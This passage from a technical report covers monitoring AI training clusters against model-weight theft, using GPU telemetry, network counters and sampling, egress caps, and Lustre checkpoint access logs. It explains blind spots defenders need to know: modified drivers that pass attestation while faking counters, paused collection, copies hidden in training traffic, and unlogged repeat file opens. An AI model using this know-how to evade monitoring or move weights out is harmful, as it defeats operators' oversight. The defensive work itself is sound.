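The activity fields have narrower meanings than their names suggest. NVIDIA's *Profiling* defines graphics engine activity as the fraction of time that any part of the graphics or compute engines was active, so the reading can be high while most of the GPU is idle. SM activity is the fraction of time that each streaming multiprocessor, the unit that runs a program's threads, had at least one group of threads active, averaged over all multiprocessors. Threads waiting for memory count as active. Tensor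 activity measures use of the circuits that multiply matrices. A tensor reading of 0.2 could mean that a fifth of the multiprocessors used these circuits at full rate for the whole period, or that all of them did for a fifth of it.

NVLink connects GPUs directly, while PCIe connects a GPU to the rest of the server. DCGM reports bytes per second for both but not where the data is going, so a burst of outgoing PCIe traffic could be a checkpoint going to a local disk or a copy going to another machine.

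The GPU driver writes its errors, which NVIDIA calls Xid messages, to the operating system's kernel log, so they are logs rather than metrics. NVIDIA notes that the cause may be hardware, NVIDIA's own software or a user's program. Code 31 is a memory-management error, which a program can trigger by using an invalid address. A series of these errors from one account is far more likely to come from a programming bug than from someone probing memory. Code 79 means that the GPU has "fallen off the bus", so the server can no longer reach it. Google Cloud treats this code as a probable hardware failure and sends the machine for repair. The name of code 110, "security fault error", isn't by itself evidence of an attack.

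DCGM can notify a program when an Xid occurs, but the registration ends after the first notification, so a program that doesn't register again will miss the next error. The kernel log is therefore the safer source for a SIEM.

Configuration readings include the driver and firmware versions, the power limit and whether memory error correction is on. Turning error correction off could help a saboteur, because memory faults would then corrupt results without warning. DCGM keeps both a target configuration and the current one, and it generally restores the target if a setting changes, so the current value may be correct again by the time an investigator looks. The metrics store will show the earlier change only if it was collecting that field.

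### Short events and missing values

DCGM samples profiling metrics once a second by default and at most ten times a second. The metrics store may collect them far less often. NVIDIA's *Usage*, a guide to its fleet-monitoring agent, includes an example configuration in which Prometheus collects metrics once a minute.

Readings at these intervals show long jobs clearly but can miss short transfers. Suppose the 512 GPUs in alee's fine-tuning job each hold an equal share of the example model's weights, about 3.9 GB. At 50 GB per second, a GPU could send its share in less than a tenth of a second. Averaged over a minute, the transfer would appear as 65 MB per second, which is easy to overlook. A store that keeps only one one-second reading per minute would usually miss it entirely. Running byte totals, such as those kept by network cards, avoid this problem because they include all traffic between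 readings.

Power readings are good evidence that a GPU worked for an hour, but they show little about any particular second. Yang and Adámek (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs with nvidia-smi and found that on the A100 and H100 the sensor sampled only 25% of the running time. Driver 530, released in May 2023, added instantaneous readings, but *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that new values still arrive only about ten times a second.

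DCGM's profiling has low overhead, but some GPUs can't read every counter at once. On those GPUs, DCGM rotates between groups of counters, which at high sampling rates can produce readings of zero for a busy GPU. On newer platforms with GPM metrics, DCGM can watch all groups together, according to NVIDIA's programming reference.

Developer tools such as Nsight Compute need the same profiling counters as DCGM, so engineers pause DCGM's collection before profiling a program. The pause affects every GPU that the node's DCGM service monitors, and DCGM publishes blank values while it lasts. On Alibaba Cloud's container service, users can disable the conflicting metrics from inside their own pod. These gaps are usually innocent, but they leave a period without profiling records. The metrics store should therefore distinguish blanks from zeros, and the operator should log who paused collection and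 when. Power and memory readings don't depend on the profiling counters, so they can partly cover the gap.

### Partitioned and shared GPUs

Attribution is easiest when each job has whole GPUs, as large training runs normally do. Smaller jobs may share a GPU in one of two ways.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a chip into up to seven isolated partitions, and DCGM can report on each. In an example from NVIDIA's documentation, two partitions each have 42 of the GPU's 98 multiprocessors. Both partitions are 98.6% active, and the figure for the whole GPU is 84.5%. If only one were active, that figure would be about 42%, so an analyst has to know the partition sizes to interpret it.

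Time-slicing lets programs take turns on the same chip without isolating their memory. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* (2025) notes that DCGM-Exporter can't associate metrics with time-sliced containers. In the forum thread *DCGM-Exporter*, a user reported that two pods sharing a GPU both showed 95% utilization, the same figure as the physical chip. NVIDIA replied that DCGM doesn't support that chip, the GB10, so data center GPUs may behave differently. On a time-sliced GPU, the node's own process list better shows who was using it. The list has to be saved while the programs are running, because their entries disappear when they exit.

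### A busy GPU with no job

Suppose a GPU in the example cluster is busy at 03:10 and the scheduler shows no job on its node. An operator can find such cases automatically by joining two tables. The first, gpu_minutes, has one row per GPU per minute, with average engine activity and memory in use. The second, allocations, has one row per node per job, with start and end times. This table needs to cover both Slurm and Kubernetes if the cluster uses both.

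```sql
SELECT g.node, g.gpu, g.time
FROM gpu_minutes AS g
LEFT JOIN allocations AS a
  ON  a.node = g.node
  AND g.time >= a.start_time - INTERVAL '5 seconds'
  AND g.time <= COALESCE(a.end_time, g.time) + INTERVAL '2 minutes'
WHERE (g.engine_active > 0.05 OR g.memory_used_gb > 2)
  AND a.job_id IS NULL;
```

The query returns every minute in which a GPU was active, or held a large amount of data, without a matching job. The COALESCE expression handles running jobs, which have no end time. The 5% and 2 GB thresholds are starting points to adjust after measuring idle nodes.

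The time tolerance is longer after a job than before it. Each row describes the minute before its timestamp, so a job can still affect a row stamped up to 60 seconds after it ends. Adding 30 seconds for the job's processes to exit and 5 seconds for clock differences gives 95 seconds, which the query rounds up to two minutes. Before a job starts, only the clock difference matters. A wider tolerance would reduce false alarms but could hide short unauthorized use between jobs.

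One unmatched minute isn't worth an alert, but five in a row probably are. Even then, most alerts will have ordinary causes:

- **Failed jobs.** Processes can survive a crash. If 1% of the cluster's 2,048 nodes were slow to clean up after each of eight failures a day, the check would flag about 160 nodes daily. Grouping alerts by the job that last used the nodes would reduce them to eight.
- **Requeued jobs.** If the allocations table lacks sacct's duplicate entries for earlier runs, hours of legitimate work on all 16,384 GPUs could appear to have no job.
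- **Repairs and health checks.** Technicians test GPUs before returning a node to service, and DCGM's own diagnostics load the chip heavily. The allocations table should include maintenance periods.
- **Late records.** If the accounting database is down, new jobs are missing from it. The controller's live job list is a better source for immediate alerts.

If none of these explains an alert, the analyst should save the process list first, then check the node's sign-in and process logs. An unknown program that someone started by hand is much stronger evidence than the GPU reading.

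The join shouldn't rely on the job labels already attached to the metrics. If the script that runs at the end of a job fails to remove its mapping file, the exporter may keep labeling later activity with the finished job. Also, if a job requests four of a node's eight GPUs, a join by node treats activity on the other four as authorized. Adding GPU numbers from the saved mapping files fixes this. Unauthorized work inside an approved job will still match a valid allocation, so finding it depends on records of the code that ran.

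### Readings through the operating system and the BMC

All the software that produces these readings runs on the node it monitors. An intruder with root access can stop the exporter, edit the mapping files or replace the driver with a modified one that reports false values. The metrics store cannot distinguish false values from real ones. As with logs, exporting readings quickly protects only those sent before the tampering. A node that stops reporting while its neighbors continue should trigger an alert, although a crash produces the same pattern.

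Telemetry can also be collected through the BMC. Omnia, an open-source toolkit for deploying clusters, polls the BMCs of Dell servers through Redfish, a standard server-management interface. Omnia's *Configure iDRAC Telemetry* calls this "out-of-band" collection because it bypasses the operating system. NVIDIA's *BMC and Out-of-Band Setup*, written for its infrastructure controller, requires a dedicated management network connecting all the BMCs.

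BMC readings are coarser but can reveal when busy GPUs are falsely reported as idle. Suppose each GPU draws 100 W when idle and 700 W under full load. Eight fully loaded GPUs would add 4.8 kW to the server's power draw. If the BMC showed that increase while DCGM reported all eight as idle, one of the two would be wrong. A single fully loaded GPU would add only 600 W, which is harder to distinguish from changes in fan speed and CPU load.

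High power draw shows that the hardware is working hard, but it doesn't identify the program or the account. Low power draw makes heavy computation unlikely, but someone could still be copying weights out of GPU memory, which doesn't take much power. Some BMCs also report on individual GPUs. The details vary by server, and NVIDIA's *Collateral References* gives only document numbers for the out-of-band specifications and telemetry catalog, which are on NVOnline, the company's partner portal. A buyer should ask the supplier for the list of available readings before relying on them.

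The BMC can be compromised too, and Guo and Tomlinson give BMC threats their own heading in NIST's draft. A root user on the server can often change BMC settings through a local connection unless an administrator has disabled it. Records of BMC logins are therefore important. A power meter in the rack provides a third reading that depends on neither the server nor its BMC, though it may cover several servers.

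### Attestation and NVIDIA's fleet service

Attestation lets a GPU prove that it is genuine and runs firmware its maker recognizes. A verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a random number used once. The GPU returns a signed reply containing the nonce and measurements of its firmware and settings. According to NVIDIA, the signing key is fused into the chip during manufacture and never exposed to the host, so root access to the server isn't enough to forge the signature. The verifier checks the signature, uses the nonce to confirm that the reply is fresh, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's published reference values.

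NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in the attestation result, including whether the measurements matched, whether secure boot was on and whether debugging was enabled. No field covers utilization, users or workloads.

GPU attestation does not check the kernel driver. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that verification still passed after loading a modified NVIDIA kernel module. The reply explained that the measurements cover the firmware stored on the card, the chip's fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the kernel driver. A GPU could therefore pass attestation while a modified driver reported false counters. Checking the driver requires separate measurements of the server's operating system.

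Attestation can also fail when nobody has tampered with the GPU. On Hopper GPUs, a permanent repair to a faulty memory channel changes the measurements, and NVIDIA warns that drivers before version 550.127.05 then report a mismatch. Attestation also doesn't fully cover the links between GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a tenant using NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode on a multi-GPU Blackwell system can't yet use attestation to verify the NVLink switches' routing tables or the software that manages the switches.

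NVIDIA combines monitoring and attestation in Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as an opt-in service. NVIDIA says the service is now generally available and free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data center GPUs. An open-source agent on each node sends telemetry to NVIDIA's cloud and has the GPUs attested daily or on demand. Altered firmware could run for almost a day between daily checks, so an on-demand check before an important run is worthwhile.

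The agent monitors GPUs from the Ampere generation onward, but attestation through the service requires Blackwell or newer, so an operator with Hopper GPUs gets only the telemetry. According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, attestation also applies only to systems outside confidential-computing mode. The agent is an ordinary service that root can stop or unenroll, so its telemetry is no harder to falsify than DCGM's.

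The release notes for NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* describe several features that affect evidence. Since version 1.5, users can request inventory reports signed by NVIDIA. The signature protects the report from later changes but doesn't guarantee that the underlying telemetry is accurate. Version 1.7 can automatically remove machines that have been offline for a set period. This option is off by default and leaves an audit trail, but a security team may prefer to investigate a silent machine before removing it. The notes also mention an out-of-band collector, which could help compare agent and BMC readings. Version 1.9 renamed the "integrity check" fields in the API to "verification check". The old names still work for now, but scripts that depend on them need updating. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*.

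### Why counters don't identify the model or data

Even accurate counters measure only the amount of work a GPU does, such as cycles and bytes, and don't record the values it processes. Two models with the same architecture but different weights perform the same matrix multiplications, so their readings can be almost identical. If alee's job switched to a different dataset with examples of the same length, DCGM's figures would barely change. NVIDIA describes its profiling metrics as "interval averages, not a kernel trace", where a kernel is a function that runs on the GPU. The metrics don't identify the kernel, line of code or instruction that produced a value.

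Memory use gives a rough upper limit on a model's size, because the weights have to fit in memory. But AI software often reserves most of a GPU's memory in advance, so a small model can appear to use nearly all of it. Patterns in the counters over time may distinguish training from other kinds of work (covered in "Detecting misuse from patterns of resource use"), but they don't show whose weights the GPU is using.

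Gould recommends a tamper-evident trail of every GPU operation. DCGM does not provide one, and even a complete list of operations wouldn't necessarily identify the data a job used. To identify that data, an investigator needs the job's saved script, the digest of its container image and the storage system's log of the files the job opened.

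## Monitoring network traffic inside the cluster and at its edge

GPU counters can show that data left a chip but not where it went. Network records can show the destination, but how reliably they do so depends on which of the training cluster's networks, usually four, carried the data.

| Network | Normal traffic | Useful records | What they leave out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPU fabric | Gradients and other exchanges between GPUs | Port counters, switch samples, fabric-management events | The user and the content |
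| Storage network | Datasets and checkpoints | Port counters, flow records | File names, which the storage servers may log (see "Logging access to training checkpoints") |
| Management network | BMC readings, software installation, administrators' logins | Flow records, login records | Commands typed during a login |
| Link to the outside | Downloads, user logins, transfers of finished models | Flow records, logs from inspection tools | Encrypted content |

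Each network needs its own baseline. A hundred gigabytes in an hour is trivial on the fabric but would be unusual from one node's management port. The management network, one of the exits that IAPS lists, needs monitoring even though it is slow. Its ports commonly run at 1 Gb/s, which is fast enough to copy the example model's weights in about four and a half hours. Collecting flow records for this network takes few resources because it carries so little traffic.

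Some clusters run storage traffic over the fabric's switches. A checkpoint write then looks much like any other burst between nodes, unless the operator can identify the storage servers' addresses.

### Why packet capture on the host misses RDMA

Tools such as tcpdump copy packets at a hook in the kernel, and RDMA transfers bypass that hook. An RDMA program uses the kernel only to set up a connection and then gives its requests directly to the network card. The card reads the data from memory (including GPU memory, on suitably configured systems), builds the packets and sends them.

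Misguided Engineering's *Packet Capture with ibdump & Wireshark* gives this explanation for InfiniBand, a network technology common in supercomputers. It also applies to InfiniBand's main rival, RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE), which sends RDMA transfers in Ethernet packets.

An engineer can still capture RDMA traffic at the network card, using ibdump for InfiniBand. For RoCE, NVIDIA's *Offloaded Traffic Sniffer* describes running tcpdump on the RDMA device instead of the usual network interface, and warns that this can slow the traffic. Some versions of tcpdump can't capture from RDMA devices. Launchpad's bug report *Enable rdma-sniffer for libpcap* says that Ubuntu's standard tcpdump listed no RDMA devices. Ubuntu released a fix, but Debian marked the request "Won't Fix". An empty capture is therefore weak evidence that a node had no RDMA traffic, and an investigator should first check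 that the tool captures a known RDMA transfer.

Because the kernel helps set up RDMA connections, Linux can list the open ones on a node and the process that owns each. Saving this list at regular intervals lets analysts link fabric traffic to a program, which they can't do from packets alone. The list doesn't include byte totals, and it misses connections that open and close between saves.

### The volume of fabric traffic

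Capturing all traffic at the switches would avoid the kernel problem but produce far too much data. The example cluster's 16,384 ports at 400 Gb/s can send up to 6.55 petabits (819 terabytes) per second. One minute of capture at that rate would produce 49 petabytes.

Keeping only the packet headers would still take too much storage. If each packet carries 4,096 bytes of data, the cluster sends up to 200 billion packets a second. At that rate, saving 64 bytes of each would produce 12.8 terabytes a second, or about 1.1 exabytes a day. Real jobs don't keep every port full, but even at a tenth of this load the headers would fill more than 100 petabytes a day.

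Full capture is still possible for one suspicious port over a few seconds. For everything else, operators rely on counters, events and samples.

### Port counters

Every port on a network card or switch keeps running totals of the bytes and packets it sends and receives. On InfiniBand, the operator has to read the 64-bit data counters, which would take decades to reach their maximum. The older 32-bit versions count in units of four bytes and stop at their maximum, which a port running at 400 Gb/s reaches in about a third of a second.

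The traffic counts at the two ends of a cable should match. An intruder with root access to a node may be able to falsify what its software reports, but the switch port at the other end keeps a separate count. If the switch received 2 TB more than the node reported sending, one of the two records is wrong. Restarts and manual resets also cause mismatches, so the operator should log them.

Traffic counters are more informative when compared with the scheduler's records. A node with no job should send very little over the fabric. If it sends 10 GB per second for several minutes, the cause may be a health check or a program that someone started outside the scheduler. During a job, the same reading is almost no evidence of a problem. A port at half load sends 1.5 TB a minute, so a copy of the weights could be hidden in ordinary training traffic.

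### Subnet-manager events and partitions

An InfiniBand network has a central program, the subnet manager, that discovers devices, gives them addresses and sets the routes between them. Its log shows when a device joined or left and when a link changed state. Each device has a hardware identifier, which the operator can compare with an inventory. An unknown identifier could belong to an unauthorized machine, but it more likely belongs to a replacement card not yet in the inventory. Administrators can reprogram the identifier on some cards, so a match doesn't prove that a device is the one listed.

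Failures cause these events every day. If each of the example cluster's eight daily failures takes down a node with eight fabric ports, the log will show 64 ports going down each day and coming back after repairs. A device that appears without a matching repair ticket therefore deserves more attention than the number of changes.

The subnet manager also controls partitions, which are groups of ports allowed to communicate. Each packet carries a partition key, and the receiving port drops the packet if the key doesn't match. Full members of a partition can communicate with all its members, while limited members can reach only full members. A dated copy of the membership table therefore shows which nodes could have exchanged data, but not which ones did.

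Ports count packets with the wrong key and can report them to the subnet manager. A burst of violations from one node may mean that someone is probing another tenant's partition, or that a job started before the new partition settings reached all its nodes. Changes to the membership table are rarer and probably more valuable to log, since an intruder who adds a node to a partition will cause no violations.

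### Congestion counters on RoCE

RoCE has no subnet manager, but its switches and cards keep detailed records of congestion. When a queue grows too long, the switch marks packets in that queue. The receiving card counts the marks and sends notices that make the sender slow down, and both cards count those notices. Switches can also send pause messages, which they count separately.

A large unauthorized copy that competes with training for the same links may raise congestion counters, but so will a failing cable, poor routing or many nodes writing checkpoints at once. A rise is therefore best treated as a reason to check other records from the same minutes. The counters don't help detect a copy that uses an idle path.

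### What packet sampling can catch

Ethernet switches, including those that carry RoCE, can also sample packets. In sFlow, a widely used method, the switch selects on average one packet in N and sends its beginning to a collector. The captured portion is the first 64 to 128 bytes, according to a TechRadar article sponsored by the monitoring company Paessler. That is enough to include the source and destination addresses. InfiniBand switches generally don't offer sFlow.

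The chance of catching a flow follows from one assumption, which Extreme Networks' *Packet Flow Sampling* states for its own switches: every packet is equally likely to be selected, whichever flow it belongs to. The chance of missing one packet is 1 − 1/N. The chance of missing all n packets in a flow is that number multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of catching at least one is:

```text
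P = 1 − (1 − 1/N)^n
```

Cloudflare's *Recommended sampling rate* mentions rates from 1 in 100 to 1 in 4,000, with lower rates for busier networks. A GPU fabric may need an even lower rate. If each packet passed one sampling switch, the example cluster at full load would generate 50 million samples a second at 1 in 4,000, or 6.4 GB per second at 128 bytes per sample. Sampling 1 in 100,000 packets would reduce this to 256 MB per second.

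The table applies the formula to a 2 TB transfer, which takes 488 million packets of 4,096 bytes, and to a flow of 300 packets.

| Sampling rate | Expected samples from 2 TB | Chance of catching the 2 TB transfer | Chance of catching 300 packets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 4.9 million | Practically 100% | 95% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 122,000 | Practically 100% | 7.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4,900 | Practically 100% | 0.3% |

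Sampling at any plausible rate will therefore record a theft of the full weights and measure its size accurately. Phaal and Panchen show in *Packet Sampling Basics* that accuracy depends on the number of samples from a flow and hardly at all on the total traffic. With c samples, the likely error (at 95% confidence) is at most about 196% divided by the square root of c. With 4,900 samples, the error is under 3%, so an analyst could easily tell a 2 TB transfer from a 14 TB checkpoint.

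A recorded transfer can still go unnoticed because training produces flows of the same size all day. To spot an unusual one, the analyst has to compare the sampled addresses with the scheduler's node lists. A two-terabyte transfer between nodes of the same job is normal, but one to a node outside the job needs an explanation, such as a checkpoint write or a recent replacement of a failed node.

A short remote login or an intruder's program checking in with an outside server might send only a few hundred packets. If the switch samples 1 in 4,000 packets, it would miss a 300-packet flow 93% of the time. Ten such flows would raise the chance of at least one sample to 53%, but one sample reveals little about a flow's size or purpose. Monitoring small flows requires complete flow records, which are practical to collect at the edge of the cluster and on the management network.

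### In-band telemetry and sensors on network cards

With in-band telemetry, switches add measurements to selected packets as they pass. These can include the switch's identity, the ports used, the time and the queue length. The last switch removes the measurements and sends them to a collector, which can reconstruct the packet's path. An investigator could use the path to check whether traffic took an unexpected route, perhaps after someone changed a switch's settings. The measurements don't identify users. In-band telemetry also requires hardware support in the switches, and the extra data uses bandwidth.

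A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. Vendors promote DPUs as security sensors that can inspect traffic without slowing the server and keep working after an intruder has taken over the host. The second claim is plausible because the monitoring software runs on the card rather than the host, but it may not hold in modes that let the host's administrator change the card's software. A buyer should test both claims under full network load and with root access to the host.

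In many GPU servers, the DPU handles storage or outside traffic, while ordinary network cards connect the GPUs to the fabric. The DPU can't inspect packets that go only through those cards, and it can't read traffic the host has encrypted unless it has the keys.

### Watching the edge

Traffic at the edge is usually light enough that routers can export a flow record for every connection, with the limits on content and identity described earlier. Many clusters translate internal addresses into a few shared public ones. Flow records collected after this translation show only the shared address, so the operator should collect them before it or save the translation log.

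Two open-source tools add detail by reading copies of the packets. Zeek logs connections, name lookups, certificates and downloaded files. Suricata mainly compares traffic with patterns from known attacks and raises alerts. Encryption limits what both tools can read, and TLS 1.3, the current version of the web's standard encryption protocol, hides even the server's certificate. By default, Zeek logs a connection only when it ends. A two-day transfer could finish before it appears in the log, so operators need an add-on that reports long connections while they are open.

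*Cray EX40 Cluster Network Intrusion Detection System* (Wild, 2023) describes a three-month test of both tools on a supercomputer's front-end traffic at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A 10 Gb/s mirror port sent a copy of a switch's traffic to a separate server, so the analysis used none of the cluster's computing power. Wild chose a mirror port over a dedicated network tap because it was cheaper.

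The tools found mostly misconfigurations:

- **Name lookups.** These made up about 35% of the captured traffic, and 97% of them were anomalous. One node tried about 40,000 times an hour to look up machines that didn't exist.
- **Failed logins.** One source failed 1,610 times in 14 hours, which both tools flagged as possible password guessing. The cause was badly configured client software.
- **Web requests.** The laboratory's proxy rejected about 37% of outbound requests, many of them to addresses that only make sense on a local network.
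- **Certificates.** Four were invalid, and staff had deliberately created all four that way.

The figures for name lookups are not quite consistent. Nine switches with a bad default setting reportedly caused only 3% of the anomalous lookups, but Wild's poster, *Cray EX40 Cluster Intrusion Detection Project* (2023), gives their rate as about 17,000 lookups an hour, which would be 30% of the combined rate. The switches were corrected partway through the test, which may explain some of the difference.

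The poster's most important finding for weight theft is that very large flows overwhelmed the server's buffers and caused packet loss, so Wild filtered them out before inspection. This is a sensible way to keep the tools running, but copying a model's weights also creates a very large flow. An operator who uses the same filter needs flow records or port counters to cover the traffic it removes. Wild also found no direct relation between traffic volume and how busy the cluster was, which made normal traffic hard to define. Wild reported no real intrusion during the test, so the results don't show how often the tools would catch one.

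Faster inspection is possible. Sun (2024), in *Intrusion Detection in High-Performance Computing*, reviews published results at higher speeds:

| System | Reported speed | Approach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suricata, earlier tuned version | Up to 20 Gb/s | Early filtering and careful configuration |
| Suricata, later version | More than 80 Gb/s | Further tuning |
| Pigasus | 100 Gb/s | A programmable chip does most of the work, with one CPU core |
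| Retina | Up to 162 Gb/s | Early removal of traffic the user doesn't need |

These results aren't directly comparable. Pigasus was tested on artificial traffic, for example, and Retina on traffic from a university campus. Sun notes that researchers often generate or replay traffic because few have access to a network that carries a constant 100 Gb/s of traffic. Even the fastest result is less than half the speed of one GPU port in the example cluster, so these tools belong at the edge.

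### Counting what leaves

Egress accounting means adding up the data that leaves a protected area and matching it to approved purposes. Suppose the edge router's port counter shows 5.2 TB going out in a day, and the transfer logs show 3.1 TB of approved dataset and model transfers. The remaining 2.1 TB is large enough to include a full copy of the weights, so someone should investigate it.

The totals should cover periods of different lengths. An alarm for more than 1 TB in an hour would miss a thief who takes 70 GB a day, but a monthly total would reach 2.1 TB. Totals by destination also help, because a storage service that receives a little data from each of fifty nodes may not stand out in any one node's record. Retransmissions and packet headers make counters read higher than transfer logs, so a small difference between the two is normal.

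A bandwidth cap goes further by limiting how fast data can leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. Dividing the example model's size of 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits, by the cap gives the time needed to move it out.

| Outbound limit | Time for 2 TB of weights | Time for a 14 TB checkpoint |
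| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 Gb/s | 27 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| 100 Mb/s | 44 hours | 13 days |
| 10 Mb/s | 18.5 days | 130 days |

Copying the example model's 2 TB of weights out of the cluster would take about 27 minutes at 10 Gb/s, so the transfer could finish before an analyst responds to the first alert. At 100 Mb/s it would take about 44 hours, which gives a security team time to respond, but only if someone also investigates alerts on weekends. The calculation should use the smallest copy worth stealing. Storing each parameter in 4 bits would shrink the example model to 0.5 TB and cut the transfer time at 100 Mb/s to about 11 hours.

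These times assume that the thief can use the whole link. If legitimate traffic takes 80 of the 100 Mb/s, the spare 20 Mb/s would carry the weights out in about nine days. Taking more would slow legitimate transfers, and users would probably complain. A cap therefore works best when it is set close to normal use and the operator investigates both unusual totals and unexplained slowdowns.

A cap on outbound data also has to cover every route out of the cluster, because a limit on the main link doesn't stop data from leaving through the management network or on a portable drive. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends restricting all outbound channels with rate limits, content quotas and enforced formats. For servers that answer users' requests, it also recommends requiring each outgoing message to match an incoming request, so that a compromised server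 can't send data unprompted.

### Anthropic's caps and the SL5 draft

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced limits on outbound traffic around its model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these limits as preliminary and more experimental than the company's other controls. The company expected to lower them over time until stealing weights before detection would be very difficult. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* adds that security systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use points to theft. The company also reported that setting the limits improved detection, because staff had to work out what data was leaving its systems and why.

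In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said the limits make large thefts slower and easier to detect, but that its protections aren't meant to stop nation-state attackers or sophisticated insiders. Its August report still lists the limits among ten controls, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), but redacts caveats on six without identifying which, so outsiders can't tell how complete the limits are. In May 2025, Anthropic had described the limits as a step toward possibly cutting off its most sensitive systems from outside networks altogether. In October 2026, it reported that it had built prototype environments to test work under extreme security.

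*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter limits to protect AI systems from the most capable state attackers. The preliminary draft keeps the weights in isolated areas called Weight Enclaves, where hardware limits the outbound rate. This limit should hold even if an attacker defeats every other control undetected. Because a rate limit slows a thief but doesn't identify one, the draft also calls for bandwidth accounting, traffic analysis and monitoring for hidden data.

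The approach depends on the weights being much larger than anything that legitimately needs to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues say other controls are necessary where this isn't true. To keep outbound traffic small, they suggest processing results inside the enclave and removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave.

A 100 Mb/s limit would make training across several sites very slow. The gradients for one step of the example model take up 2 TB at 2 bytes each, as much as the weights, and would take 44 hours to send uncompressed. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under their rules, which require encrypted physical media for transfers above the limit. They mention daily exchanges of gradients on physical media as one speculative alternative. Off-site backups would also be slow, since a 14 TB checkpoint would take 13 days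 to send.

Strict limits on outbound traffic can also harm legitimate users who need a model's output, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* warns. If a company's models write 1 TB of text a day, sending it takes an average of 93 Mb/s. A 100 Mb/s cap would leave almost no spare capacity for busy hours, but a higher cap would let a thief send out more data at night, when customers use less of the capacity.

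Compression eases the conflict because text compresses far better than weights. Shrinking the company's text tenfold would cut average traffic to about 9 Mb/s, so a cap of 20 Mb/s would leave room for peaks. At that rate, even a thief using the whole link would need more than nine days to send out 2 TB of weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also proposes having the most capable model send only very short answers to a weaker model outside, which would then write the full text. That would allow a much lower cap, but the quality of the answers would depend partly on the weaker model.

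## Logging access to training checkpoints

Flow records can show that two terabytes left a storage server, but the storage system's own logs are needed to identify which files a client opened. Most storage systems don't log reads until an administrator turns on read logging. A checkpoint also exists in several places, which have different logs.

### The copies of one checkpoint

A training job usually copies the checkpoint from GPU memory to the node's main memory so the GPUs can resume training. It then writes the copy to a disk in the node, shared storage, or both. Other software may later move selected checkpoints to an object store and old ones to an archive.

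| Copy | Record of someone reading it |
| --- | --- |
| GPU memory and node memory | None in any storage log |
| Local disk | The operating system's file-access log, if an administrator enabled it |
| Parallel file system | Changelog or file audit log, often off by default |
| Object store | Access log or audit event, usually off by default |
| Archive | Restore request, then the log of wherever the restored copy goes |

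If Lockwood's explanation is right, most checkpoints stay on the local disks, where logging is weakest. But each node in the example cluster writes only its own eight shards, about 6.8 GB, so a thief would have to copy shards from all 2,048 nodes to assemble a full checkpoint. Shared storage is the best place to start logging access because one account on one machine can read everything there.

### Lustre changelogs

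Lustre is an open-source parallel file system, which spreads files over many servers so that thousands of nodes can use them at once. Its metadata servers hold file names and permissions, and separate object storage servers hold the contents. To read a shard, a node sends an open request to a metadata server and then fetches the bytes directly from the object storage servers.

The changelog is a journal on the metadata server's storage. A setting called the mask determines which types of record it contains. These are the types most relevant to checkpoints, according to Lustre's manual:

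| Record type | Event | In the default mask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CREAT, UNLNK | Creation or removal of a file | Yes |
| RENME, RNMTO | Renaming | Yes |
| TRUNC, SATTR | Truncation or change of attributes | Yes |
| CLOSE | Closing a file | Yes |
| OPEN | Opening a file | No |
| NOPEN | Denied attempt to open a file | No |

By default, the log shows that a job created a shard and that someone later deleted it, but not whether anyone opened it. An administrator can set the mask to ALL, or to a list that includes OPEN and NOPEN. A new list replaces the old one, so setting the mask to OPEN alone would stop the log from recording creations. Each metadata target (a storage volume on a metadata server) has its own mask, and a large file system may have several targets.

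A record of a node opening a shard for reading might look like this:

```text
41827 10OPEN 03:12:07.418220913 2026.11.18 0x0
  t=[0x200000402:0x3a1:0x0] ef=0x7 u=2114:500
  nid=10.20.4.17@o2ib m=r--
```

In a Lustre OPEN record, "t" gives the file's identifier, "u" the numeric user and group IDs, "nid" the client's network address and "m" the access mode. The sample OPEN records in the manual have no file name. Lustre can convert an identifier to a path while the file exists, but training jobs soon delete most checkpoints. The CREAT record has both the identifier and the name, so the security team should build a lookup table from CREAT records and keep it after the files are deleted.

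While an account has a file open, Lustre does not record further opens of that file by the same account in the same mode. This keeps a parallel job from flooding the log, but a second reader using the training job's account could go unrecorded. By default, Lustre records denied opens at most once every 60 seconds for each user and file.

These logs take little storage. *Lustre Audit with Changelogs* (Buisson, 2017) reports a test on 10,000 files that generated three records per file created, two per file read and one per file removed, at about 125 bytes each. If the example cluster saves one shard per GPU every 30 minutes, it creates 786,432 files a day, which would add 2.4 million records, or 295 MB.

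Speed is a bigger concern because the records arrive in bursts, about 49,000 for each save. When Buisson ran 32 clients hard enough to saturate the metadata storage, the changelog file became the bottleneck. He suggested putting the file on a separate device or in memory for such workloads. A separate device seems the better choice for evidence, since a crash could erase records held only in memory.

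### When the changelog consumer stops

Lustre records nothing in the changelog until an administrator registers a consumer, a program that reads the records. It then keeps each record on the metadata server's disks until every registered consumer has acknowledged it, as *Distributed Lustre activity tracking* (2015) explains. The consumer should therefore send each batch to the SIEM and acknowledge it only after the SIEM confirms receipt.

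If the consumer crashes, Lustre keeps the unread records at first, so a consumer that restarts within a day or two can catch up. But when the changelog is almost full, Lustre tries to recover space by unregistering consumers that have been idle too long, according to Faccini's patch description in *LU-7340 mdd*. Lustre then stops keeping the backlog for an unregistered consumer, and if no other consumer is registered, it also stops recording.

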